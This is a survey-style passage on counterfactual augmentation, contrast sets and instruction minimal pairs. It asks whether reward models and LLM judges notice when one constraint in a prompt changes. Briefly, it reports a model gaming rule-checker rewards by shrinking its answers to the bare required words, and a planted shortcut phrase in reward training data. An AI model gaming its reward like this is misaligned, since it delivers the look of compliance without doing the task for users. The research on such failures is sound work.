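A poor result on a contrast set reveals a failure, but a good one doesn't prove that a model has learned the task, because no set covers every neighbour of an item. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which also applies to instruction pairs.

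These scores are dated, since they come from BERT, RoBERTa and similar models from around 2018 to 2020. A more recent contrast set, from *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), tests whether a system can tell misogynistic uses of a slur from mentions or condemnations of it in a mixture of Hindi and English. Simple classifiers reached accuracies of 0.68 to 0.93 and a pair consistency of at most 0.82, while a frontier language model matched all 416 labels. The frontier model's run also served as a check on the labels and was not an independent evaluation, but it suggests that short contrast sets with a single decision can be too easy for the best current models.

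Related tests still give mixed results. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that models often assign probabilities that are inconsistent under negation, and that larger models are not always more consistent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models give the same answers when benchmark questions are paraphrased. The correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.79 among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters, but −0.51 among smaller models, since a weak model can give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase.

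### Training on the edits

Counterfactual data augmentation adds examples with the same kind of edit to the training set. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise about 2,500 IMDb reviews. The workers had to reverse each review's sentiment, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes.

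For example, the word "horror" is associated with negative sentiment in the original reviews, so a simple classifier learns to treat it as a sign of a negative review. Someone who rewrites a negative review of a horror film as a positive one has no reason to remove the word. It then appears in both versions, once with each label, and no longer predicts either.

A linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews scored 80.0% on original test reviews and 51.0%, about chance, on revised ones. Trained only on revised reviews, it had the opposite problem, scoring 58.3% on originals and 91.2% on revised reviews. Training on both gave 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on revised reviews. BERT, which was pretrained on much more text, had less to gain. Trained on 3,400 originals, it scored 90.2% on originals and 86.1% on revised reviews. When revised reviews replaced half of that training set, it scored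 88.5% on originals and 95.1% on revised reviews.

The benefit extended beyond film reviews. With equal amounts of training data, the mixed set raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of classifier and three new domains, the mixed set led to lower accuracy in only one case, by less than a percentage point.

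The inference data from the same study are the closest relative of an instruction pair. In one set, workers edited the premise and left the hypothesis alone, so the same hypothesis had different correct labels depending on the sentence before it. The hypothesis is like a fixed response, and the premise like the prompt. In the other set, workers edited the hypothesis under a fixed premise, which resembles ordinary preference data, where two responses answer the same prompt. BERT's accuracy depended heavily on which set it had trained on:

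| Training data | Original pairs | Edited premise | Edited hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 3,300 with edited hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 3,300 with edited premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 8,300 mixed: originals and both kinds of edit | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

Training on edited hypotheses did little for accuracy on edited premises, and training on edited premises didn't help with edited hypotheses either. If prompts are like premises and responses are like hypotheses, comparing responses to one prompt is a poor way to teach a scorer how to handle changes in the prompt. Training seems to require both comparisons between responses and comparisons between prompts.

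Kaushik and colleagues also trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, using all 500,000 original pairs. It labelled 69.0% of original test items correctly. On items with edited premises it scored 15.4%, well below the 34.6% it would have got by always choosing the most common label. Each edit changed the correct label but left the hypothesis the same, so the original label was always wrong. A scorer that ignores the prompt fails a well-built instruction pair for the same reason.

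### The gain disappears against equal amounts of plain data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether those inference edits help on unfamiliar text. They trained RoBERTa on three kinds of training data: the 8,300 original and edited examples, five random samples of 8,300 unedited SNLI examples each, and the 1,700 original examples that had been edited. They then tested it on MNLI, which poses the same task with sentences from ten other sources.

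The edited set beat the 1,700 starting examples but not the plain sets of equal size. One possible reason is that its language was less varied than that of the plain sets. It contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the plain sets and 21,500 in the starting examples. Four or five versions of one sentence pair contain less new language than four or five separate pairs. Huang and colleagues assume that an edit takes a crowd worker about as long as a new example. If so, collecting edits as training data was no better a use of workers' time than collecting new examples.

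One test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. On this test, models trained on the edited set did worse than those trained on either of the other sets. Huang and colleagues suspected that the editors had often used negation to create contradictions, which would strengthen the existing shortcut of treating negation as a sign of contradiction.

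These results don't contradict the sentiment results, which also compared sets of equal size. The tasks differ, and Kaushik and colleagues tested their inference models only on SNLI and its revisions. Still, the edits clearly helped with some changes and not others.

### How an edit to one feature can teach neglect of another

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, answered with a small linear model. It takes five steps.

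In the data, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has relevant features with mean y·μr and shortcut features with mean y·μs, where μr and μs both have length 1. Both sets of features have added noise of variance 1. At test time, the relevant features keep their relation to the label, but the shortcut features may no longer be related to it.

When trained without edits, least-squares regression gives the weights (μr/3, μs/3). It relies on both kinds of feature equally because nothing in the data distinguishes them. The best weights that ignore the shortcut are (μr/2, 0).

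**3. Complete edits** reverse the label by moving all the relevant features to the other class's mean, a shift of −2y·μr, and leave the shortcut features unchanged. Each shortcut value then occurs once with each label, so its correlation with the label is zero. Regression on the originals and edits together recovers the ideal weights (μr/2, 0).

**4. Incomplete edits.** The relevant features now fall into two groups, and the editor changes only the first. The second group keeps its values when the label reverses, as the shortcut does, so regression gives it a weight of zero too. The weights are (μ1/(1 + a), 0, 0), where a is the squared length of the first group's part of μr, which is its share of the relevant signal.

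**5. The comparison.** Measure error as the average squared gap between a model's output and the ideal model's output, on test data where the shortcut is pure noise. Without edits the error is 1/6. With incomplete edits it is

(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)),

which exceeds 1/6 whenever a is below 1/2.

Joshi and He give the threshold as about 0.767, but their proof omits a term for the correlation between the edited and unedited relevant features, which both vary with the label. Including that term gives a threshold of 1/2. The correction doesn't change their conclusion that a model trained on edits covering too few of the relevant features does worse than one trained without edits.

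The threshold also depends on the shortcut. If the squared length of μs is s instead of 1, the same algebra gives an error of s/(2(2 + s)) without edits, and incomplete edits do harm when

a < 1/(1 + s).

To be worthwhile, edits need to cover only a fifth of the relevant signal when the shortcut is strong (s = 4), but four-fifths when it is weak (s = 1/4).

### Do real edits behave this way?

Joshi and He sorted the edits of Kaushik and colleagues by type, such as replacing single words, inserting words or replacing whole phrases. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples plus 700 edits of one type, and compared it with training on 1,400 plain examples. Accuracy on edits of different types was as follows:

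| Training data | Test: word replacement | Test: insertion | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Word replacement | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Insertion | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacement | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions and reduced it on the other two, as the linear model predicts. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, probably because that broad category overlaps with the others.

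The size of the harm is less certain. The negation test has only 80 items, so the fall from 69.3% to 55.0% is about 11 answers. When Joshi and He drew other training samples, models trained on word replacement did slightly better on insertions than models trained on plain data, though models trained on insertions still did worse on negation. In a larger experiment with 7,000 examples, only 10% of them edits, the harm largely disappeared. Models trained with insertions scored 77.3% on negation, the same as those trained on plain data.

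Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, were also milder. With 683 word replacements among 9,427 training examples, accuracy rose on all five types of edit tested; on changes of quantity, for example, it rose from 61.0% to 70.8%. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation (from 62.6% to 72.9%) and insertions (from 57.1% to 65.4%), but slightly lowered it on word and phrase replacements.

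To test diversity directly, Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and increased the number of edit types in it. Accuracy on MNLI rose, but some of the rise may have come from diluting a weak type. The series began with insertions alone, which had the lowest overall accuracy of the three types they trained on separately. Adding more of the existing edits helped less. Training on edited data gave higher MNLI accuracy than training on plain SNLI below about 2,000 examples, but lower accuracy above that. The effect of the edits also depended on the model. With equal amounts of data, BERT did about equally well with edits (60.2%) and without (59.7%), while RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, did worse with them (70.0%) than without (73.8%).

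They also confirmed the suspicion about negation. Contradictions made up a larger share of the hypotheses containing a word such as "not" in the edited data than in the original data. On MNLI items that contain a negation but are not contradictions, models trained on the edits scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on plain data.

### When do edits remove a correlation?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked out what a set of edits must look like to remove such word-level shortcuts. They make the strong assumption that no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task, since a word's effect depends on context. "Amazing" may be more common in positive reviews, but a reader who relied on that alone would misread "not amazing" and any sarcasm. This is stricter than the view of Kaushik and colleagues, who call a feature spurious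 only if it has no causal path to the label. Someone who only wants accurate predictions on real reviews could reject the assumption and keep using "amazing" as a cue.

Collecting data selectively can bias it. Suppose a collector throws out a share r of the negative examples that contain "amazing". Among the remaining examples with that word, the proportion of positives is 1/(2 − r) instead of 1/2. With r = 0.5, the proportion is two-thirds, and collecting more data the same way won't change it.

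Now let people edit examples from this biased set. Call s the probability that an edit changes the label, and e the probability that a word now in the text is there because the editor added it. (This s is unrelated to the shortcut strength above.) If everything is independent, the formula in their proof simplifies to

bias after editing = bias before editing × (1 − e) × (1 − 2s),

where bias is the distance from 1/2. There are three ways to reach zero: start from unbiased data, add every word that was missing (e = 1), or change the label half the time (s = 1/2). Only the last is practical.

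The edited contrast sets from 2020 fit this. In BoolQ, the median word had an s of 0.429, and almost no word still detectably predicted the answer. In IMDb, every edit changed the label, so s was 1, and the edited reviews showed as much word-level bias as the originals.

When s = 1, the formula gives −1 times the original bias for words that the editor left alone. The bias in the edited texts is as strong as in the originals but in the opposite direction, so training on edits alone replaces one shortcut with its reverse. Kaushik and colleagues saw this when a classifier trained only on revisions failed on originals. Training on both members of every pair cancels the two biases. An instruction pair that keeps all four cells balances every feature of the responses in this way, because each response appears once as a match and once as a mismatch.

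The balance doesn't extend to the words that editors choose to add. The proof assumes that whether an edit changes the label is independent of which words it touches, and Gardner, Merrill and colleagues concede that human edits can't really satisfy this. People who need a contradiction reach for "not". Their recommendation is to change the label about half the time, and to monitor each word's association with the label as the data grow. A word is suspect when its proportion with one label exceeds

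1/2 + z/(2√n),

where n is the number of times it occurs and z sets how strict the test is. With z = 2, that is 60% for a word that occurs 100 times and 51% for one that occurs 10,000 times, so a large dataset will show biases that a small one would hide. In instruction data, invariance pairs can supply the edits that leave the label unchanged.

### More varied, looser or more accurate edits

If narrow edits are the problem, one remedy is to vary them. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022; unrelated to the CORE-100 benchmark) first searches millions of sentences for ones that resemble an example but carry the opposite label. It then gives words from those sentences to GPT-3, which uses them to edit the original example. Without the retrieved words, GPT-3 used negation about twice as often in its edits.

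On IMDb, adding about 1,700 of these edits to the training data raised a classifier's accuracy on SST-2, another set of film reviews, from 84.6% to 90.8%. Accuracy was 88.2% with human edits and 88.4% with GPT-3 edits made without retrieval. For inference, the clearest gain was on HANS, a test built to defeat the shortcut that shared words mean entailment. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 72.6% with CORE but fell to 64.4% with GPT-3 alone. Human edits remained better on contrast sets (86.7% against 84.6%).

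These gains came even though about 40% of the generated examples had wrong labels. The edits made up only 3% to 7% of the training data, which may have limited the effect of those errors. CORE's edits were also much larger than human ones, with a normalised edit distance of 0.51 compared with 0.16, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from variety and how much from looser editing.

In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) deliberately allowed looser edits. A language model tuned to one sentiment wrote new sentences that kept the original's main concepts, such as "film" or "source material", but reversed its sentiment. With 2,203 generated examples added to 8,173 originals, the version of the method that kept more of the original wording scored 91.9% on Amazon reviews, compared with 90.4% without augmentation and 91.0% with automatic antonym swaps. Human edits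 also scored 91.9% on Amazon reviews and did better on Twitter posts (80.3% against 78.7%).

When Howard and colleagues chose the generated sentences closest to the originals, accuracy on contrast sets was 89.3%, against 88.4% for the most distant ones. Dropping the shared concepts hurt performance on nearly every test. They conclude that the best degree of similarity lies somewhere between a minimal edit and a free rewrite. But only about half of the sentences in one version reversed the sentiment, so they advise against using them as test items. Likewise, a loose or mislabelled instruction pair might still be useful in a large training set, but in a test it makes the score impossible to interpret.

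Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, instead keep the label and change the shortcut. In hospital notes, for example, a doctor's writing style may predict a diagnosis because certain patients go to certain doctors. Rewriting each note in other doctors' styles breaks that link. In the terms used for instructions, the original and rewritten notes are invariance pairs, and making them requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

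Feder and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting classifier's error. The bound includes the classifier's error on the augmented data, a term that shrinks with sample size, and the average distance between the generated texts and what the other doctors would really have written, so poor rewrites weaken the guarantee. On restaurant reviews with an artificial shortcut, careful rewrites raised accuracy from 64% to 75%, while extra examples that a language model wrote without that guidance lowered it to 62%. They also simulated rewrites that moved the shortcut only part of the way. When the shortcut was strong, augmentation still beat the alternatives, even with an average shift about a fifth of the correct size.

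### What this predicts when every instruction pair edits length

No experiment above involved instructions, so what follows is inference from classification tasks.

Suppose every training pair changes a word limit. One pair might be "Describe Lisbon in under 50 words, without commas" and "Describe Lisbon in over 100 words, without commas". A response contains the same commas under either prompt, so any change in whether it follows the prompt comes from the word limit. The ban on commas is then like Joshi and He's unedited feature, because it matters but nothing in the pairs shows that it does.

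What happens next depends on the training loss. Take a scorer that adds α points if the length is right and β points if there are no commas. Let c1 and c2 be 1 if y1 and y2 avoid commas, and 0 otherwise. The four-cell difference is

D = α(1 + 1 − 0 − 0) + β(c1 + c2 − c2 − c1) = 2α.

The comma term cancels, so training on D raises α and leaves β unchanged. But if the scorer learns to label single cells as matched or mismatched on length, and the responses vary in their use of commas, comma use is uncorrelated with the labels and training pushes β towards zero. The same applies to accuracy and good prose, which also stay the same when only the prompt changes. Length-only pairs should therefore improve sensitivity to length under either loss, but they should not improve sensitivity to commas and may reduce it under the single-cell loss.

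A real language model has no separate α and β, so training on length could improve or worsen how well it follows other constraints. Current models also start with some ability to follow many kinds of constraint, unlike a regression that starts from nothing, so it is safer to predict no improvement on unedited constraints than a loss.

Joshi and He's experiments suggest two precautions, which are spreading a fixed number of pairs over many kinds of constraint instead of collecting thousands of pairs on word limits, and mixing the pairs with ordinary preference data, in which commas, accuracy and style still affect which response wins. Their design also provides a way to test the prediction, by leaving one kind of constraint, such as banned words, out of the training pairs and measuring the model's sensitivity to it afterwards. The baseline should be a model trained on the same amount of ordinary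 data, because a comparison with a model given no extra training would not separate the effect of the pairs from the effect of training longer.

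## Do reward models and judges notice when one instruction changes?

In 2023, Shen and colleagues adapted contrast sets to reward models in a benchmark called Contrast Instructions. Each item has two similar prompts and a good response to each, so pairing every prompt with every response gives the same four cells as the Lisbon table. For example, one prompt asks for the three primary colours in the subtractive colour model, and the other asks for those in the additive model. The response to the first names cyan, magenta and yellow, and the response to the second names red, green and blue.

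The researchers used software to find these prompts in four datasets, rather than editing prompts by hand. The datasets contained responses that people had ranked: Stack Exchange answers, translations, news summaries and paraphrases of tweets. The software converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selected pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, where 1 means identical. The upper limit excluded pairs containing the same request.

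The benchmark has two measures. Response consistency is how often

r(x1, y1) > r(x1, y2),

which compares two cells in a row of the table. Instruction consistency is how often

r(x1, y1) > r(x2, y1),

which compares two cells in a column.

### Close to guessing on similar prompts

Shen and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from the language model LLaMA-7B, and averaged the results. Guessing would score 50% in every column. The human figures come from majority votes by three of the researchers on 100 items.

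| Scorer | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Accuracy on ordinary test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 53.6 | 49.4 | 75.6 |
| With synonyms and score averaging | 57.3 | 54.1 | 75.9 |
| Trained on contrast pairs | 64.2 | 62.9 | 76.6 |
| Humans | 82.8 | 81.7 | – |

The standard models ranked three-quarters of ordinary pairs correctly but did little better than guessing when the competing response was a good answer to a similar prompt. Ordinary pairs don't reveal this weakness because both responses address the same prompt.

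Some items have no clear answer. For example, two of the tweets report that EJ Manuel was the first quarterback picked in a draft, so a paraphrase of either would roughly fit the other. Humans score about 82%, which suggests that such items are fairly common.

Other items pair prompts that differ in subject, a far larger change than the single constraint that varies in an instruction minimal pair. In one, the article to summarise is about either a woman left homeless in New York by a storm or a couple in Devon who had almost given up hope of having a child. Response consistency on the summaries was 47.7%, so that reward model seems to have made little use of the article. That is a more basic failure than overlooking a word limit, and the benchmark doesn't measure the two separately.

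Instruction consistency has a further weakness, because pairwise training doesn't determine the offset between two prompts' scores. If a large offset raises every score under x1, both y1 and y2 score higher under x1, which is correct only for y1. The model then gets 50% regardless of what it has learned about the prompts. Response consistency has a similar problem, because a reward model that favours the longer response under both prompts gets one of the two comparisons right. The four-cell difference, which can be computed from the four scores in each item, removes both biases and would be a fairer test.

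The results are also dated. Most of the newer reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested could usually distinguish the prompt a response was written for from random prompts, so their scores depend at least partly on the prompt. Distinguishing it from similar prompts is a harder test.

### What training on contrast pairs changed

Shen and colleagues tried two remedies that need few extra resources and don't use contrast pairs. During training, they replaced words in some responses with synonyms. During scoring, they averaged each response's score with the scores of very similar training examples. Together, these changes raised both kinds of consistency by four or five points.

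Training on items in the Contrast Instructions format raised response consistency by 10.6 points and instruction consistency by 13.5. The researchers call this comparison unfair because the training and test items have the same format. Even with that advantage, the trained models scored about 19 points below humans. Accuracy on ordinary pairs rose by only one point, so a developer who tracked only that figure would have missed most of the improvement.

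They then used reinforcement learning to train two chatbots on Stack Exchange questions, one with the standard reward model and one with a reward model trained on contrast pairs. Human raters scored the answers from 0% to 100%. The second chatbot scored higher on usefulness (57.8% against 50.9%) and about the same on factuality (50.0% against 49.1%) and relevance (92.2% against 92.4%). On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, it scored 3.89 against 3.44 for single questions and 3.18 against 2.39 for longer exchanges.

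The reason usefulness improved is unclear. A reward model that better matches answers to questions should mainly improve relevance, but relevance was already near its ceiling. The better reward model may have distinguished more finely between on-topic answers, and the raters would have recorded the resulting improvement as usefulness.

### Altered questions in mathematics

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models that grade mathematical solutions. These models are trained on solutions labeled right or wrong, and they estimate the probability that a solution is correct. The labels fix the offset between scores on different prompts, so a raw change in score is more informative for these models than for a reward model trained on preferences.

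The researchers kept each solution fixed and either deleted the question, replaced it with one from another problem, or changed its numbers at random. Deleting the question affected the scores least and changing its numbers affected them most, particularly on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and make little use of the question.

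They also measured the effect on best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four benchmarks. An outcome reward model learns from the final result, and a process reward model learns from labels on each step.

| Solver and reward model | No selection | Question intact | Question deleted | Wrong question |
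|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, process model, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, outcome model, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, process model, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Reward models that did not see the question still achieved 71% to 81% of the improvement from selection. A grader can check much of the reasoning from the solution alone, because a worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and states what it is calculating. Deleting the question leaves these cues in place, just as the original function names left cues in the programming problems of Ismailov and Asanova.

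Changing the numbers in the question comes closest to an instruction minimal pair. It makes most correct solutions wrong, so a good grader would lower their scores sharply. Xu and colleagues measured only the absolute size of the change in score, so its direction is unknown. Still, the reward models clearly depended on the question when it conflicted with the solution. The results with wrong questions also support this. When the question comes from a different problem, every solution is wrong, so the reward model has no correct one to select. With the Llama solver, accuracy in this case fell slightly below the level without selection.

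The result may not extend to constraints on form. Numbers appear in both a problem and its solution, so a reward model can detect a conflict by comparing the two texts. But a 50-word limit appears only in the prompt, so the model has to count the words in the response to detect a violation.

### A judge under reversed criteria

A more direct test of LLM judges reverses the criterion and keeps the response the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark in which doctors wrote criteria for answers to health questions. The small language model Mistral-7B rewrote criteria to mean the opposite, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then judged each response against both versions. Its verdict should always have changed, but it changed in only 16.8% of pairs when the responses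 came from Gemma and 32.2% when they came from LLaMA.

The judge in Bagaria and colleagues' study rejected most responses under either version of the criterion. It answered "violated" both times in 82.4% of the Gemma pairs and 64.7% of the LLaMA pairs, and "satisfied" both times in only 0.8% and 3.1%. Given how rarely it answered "satisfied" under either version, two unrelated verdicts would have differed in about 17% and 33% of pairs, almost exactly as often as the judge's verdicts did. A judge that ignored the reversal would have changed its verdict less often. Bagaria and colleagues describe the judge as retaining its original verdict, but these results suggest that its verdict on one version did not predict its verdict on the other.

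Some of the double rejections may be correct. If a criterion requires the response to recommend calling an ambulance and its reversal requires the response to advise against it, a response that never mentions ambulances violates both. The manual check compared only the criteria, so it would have missed such cases.

The judge also did badly when the criterion stayed fixed. For each of 493 criteria, Mistral-7B wrote one response meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge told them apart in 37.7% of pairs and got them the wrong way round in 17.8%. It accepted 59% of the responses meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. Either the judge was weak or many of the responses didn't satisfy or violate the criterion as intended. In both cases, the reversal test can't separate a failure to register the changed criterion from these other problems.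 The researchers also sampled the verdicts with some randomness, so some of the changes in verdict were probably due to chance.

In a separate experiment, Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, and it performed well above chance. Kaushik and colleagues had similarly trained a classifier on hypotheses without premises. But a perfect judge's verdicts would also be partly predictable, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this and ran the reversal tests to address it.

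### More capable judges

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger judges on a related task. It has 141 instructions containing 653 constraints. A small model wrote a response to each instruction, and people labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no" according to whether the response met it. For example, one instruction bans the letter "e", and the response includes "A fox hops near a lone tree." The judges had to reproduce these labels.

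The table shows results for three commercial models with reasoning switched on. Macro-F1 gives the three labels equal weight and falls when a judge misses cases of a label or applies it wrongly. The last row is calculated from the label counts.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Verdicts changed by rearranging the judge's prompt | Verdicts changed by rewording the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.598 | 2.9% | 4.0% |
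| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 0.637 | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.9% | 0.616 | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Always "yes" | 85.0% | 0.306 | 0% | 0% |

The responses met 555 of the 653 constraints, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2. The judges' macro-F1 scores show that they detect violations, but not reliably. They did worst on "partial" constraints, which they labelled "yes" more often than "partial". These estimates are rough, since the benchmark has only 65 constraints labelled "no" and 33 labelled "partial".

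The last two columns measure invariance. Lee and colleagues reordered the list of constraints, changed its formatting or moved sections of the judge's prompt. They also paraphrased or rearranged responses, and people confirmed that these edits did not affect the labels. None of these changes should alter a verdict, and they had switched off random sampling. They didn't reverse any constraints, so the benchmark doesn't show how often these judges would change a verdict that ought to change. But it provides a baseline for such a test. If editing a constraint changed 8% of GPT-5.2's verdicts, that would be no more than the effect of rearranging the prompt.

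### Judging the whole document or the relevant part

A judge may also miss a violation because it has too much text to search. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which a model drafts a document from an outline and most constraints apply to a single section. For example, one section might have to be in German and another might have to include a table. To choose a judge, they had people label 305 constraint-response pairs, 227 as compliant and 78 as violations. They then compared judges that saw the whole document with judges that saw only the relevant part.

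| Judge | Text shown | Violations caught (of 78) | Compliant cases accepted (of 227) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Whole document | 10 | 224 | 0.541 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Relevant part | 33 | 221 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole document | 4 | 205 | 0.444 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Relevant part | 49 | 131 | 0.558 |

When given only the relevant part, Gemma-4-31B caught three times as many violations and still accepted nearly all the compliant cases. Qwen2.5-32B mostly became stricter, catching 45 more violations but wrongly rejecting 74 more compliant cases.

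Goldstein and colleagues say the judges improved because they no longer had to find the right passage in a long document. However, when the judges received only the relevant part, they also received a short request for that section and the one constraint in question, instead of the original prompt and all its constraints. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing the other constraints.

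Under either explanation, an experimenter using instruction pairs should ask the judge about the edited constraint alone and show it only the text that constraint applies to. When shown the whole document, Gemma-4-31B accepted 96% of all cases, and a judge that accepts nearly everything will rarely change its verdict when a constraint changes.

A scorer can also make the opposite error by rewarding constraints while ignoring the task. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a training set from Pyatkin and colleagues, using only rule checkers as the reward. The model's score on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 43.0%, but its median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. Some answers that received full reward contained little more than the required words. Pyatkin and colleagues had added a general quality score to counter this problem. Answers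 did not shrink like this when most of the reward came from judged requirements on content. Scoring an instruction pair only on the edited constraint would, like the rule checkers, ignore whether the answer does the task.

### When the score should stay the same

Some one-word edits should not affect a fixed response's score. Demir and colleagues found that their reward model favoured a response when the prompt contained "white" or described a man. They assembled about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct response needs. A person's sex might matter to a question about medical screening but not to one about fixing a bicycle. The same edit can therefore create a sensitivity pair in one prompt and an invariance pair in another, so someone has to judge each task.

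A score difference on an invariance pair isn't always harmful. Demir and colleagues trained models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. If the reward model adds the same amount to every response under one prompt, the comparison removes it. But if the reward model scores a warm tone higher when the prompt names one group and a plain list higher when it names another, GRPO trains the model to answer the two groups differently. The four-cell difference measures only this change in preference, which is the effect that matters for training.

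They considered several ways to remove the unwanted preference. One is to score each response under both prompts, swapping words such as "she" and "he" where necessary, and use the average as the reward. This lowers the reward for a response that does well under only one prompt, but it doesn't penalise the gap between the two scores. Another is to bring the average rewards for the two prompts closer together, but the offset between the prompts can create a gap even when the responses are equally good.

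Their final method avoids the offset by comparing responses under the same prompt. Let τ(y) be the response y with its demographic words swapped. Training then adds a penalty of

½ ( E[r(x1, y1)] − E[r(x1, τ(y2))] )² + ½ ( E[r(x2, y2)] − E[r(x2, τ(y1))] )²,

where E is the average over the model's responses. Each bracket contains only one prompt, so its offset cancels. If the model serves both groups equally well, swapping the words should make the two sets of responses score the same.

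Demir and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning improved overall quality but widened the differences between groups. Their methods reduced them without lowering quality, and the models still adapted their answers where the demographic information mattered. Training only on edits that should change the score could make a model over-sensitive, and including pairs like these could offset that.

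### Training with responses from other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to make reward models depend more on the prompt by changing their training data. In ordinary preference data, both responses address the prompt, so a reward model can often pick the preferred response without using the prompt. For example, if the longer response is preferred in 80% of pairs, a model that always picks the longer response is 80% accurate.

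Their remedy reuses responses from other examples. For instance, a prompt about Lisbon with a preferred and a rejected response also gets the four responses from two unrelated examples, such as a recipe and a piece of code. Each Lisbon response should beat each of the four unrelated ones, which gives eight new comparisons. Any two unrelated responses should tie, which gives six more. A response with bold headings now wins under its own prompt and loses or ties under others, so bold headings predict the winner much less reliably.

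Most of these comparisons are easy. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a standard reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these to the original 700,000 pairs produced 2.4 million training examples. Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, changed as follows:

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
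|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
| RRM | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |

The largest gain was on hard chat questions, while reasoning got worse. The new model trained on more than three times as many examples, but extra training alone is unlikely to explain the results, because the researchers found that one pass over the data worked best.

They then used each reward model to choose preference pairs for DPO. The model trained with RRM scored 8.31 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.27 for the model trained with the standard reward model. RRM also raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5% to 52.5%, even though the answers were 29% shorter. Leaving out the ties made little difference (8.44 and 51.7%), so most of the benefit came from comparisons between relevant and irrelevant responses.

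In another test, they planted a shortcut by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. Each model then chose among new responses, some of which began with the same phrase. RRM picked those less often than the standard model did.

A reward model can reject a response about tiramisu under a Lisbon prompt because it is off topic, without registering any constraint. Instruction minimal pairs would make the same method more demanding by comparing two responses about Lisbon under each of two word limits. The preferred response should change with the limit. Each comparison uses a single prompt, so both fit the ordinary training loss.

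### Separate pairs for sensitivity and neutrality

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combined sensitivity and neutrality in a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or clarity, and then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. For neutrality, two answers appear under an unrelated question with the label "tie". If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

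−½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ],

which is smallest when Δ is zero.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with standard training and their own version of RRM, all based on the language model Gemma-2-9B. The pairwise models in the table take both responses as input and predict which is better, while the Bradley–Terry models score each response separately.

| RewardBench accuracy | Standard | RRM | Crome |
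|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Pairwise, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Pairwise, reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Bradley–Terry, average | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
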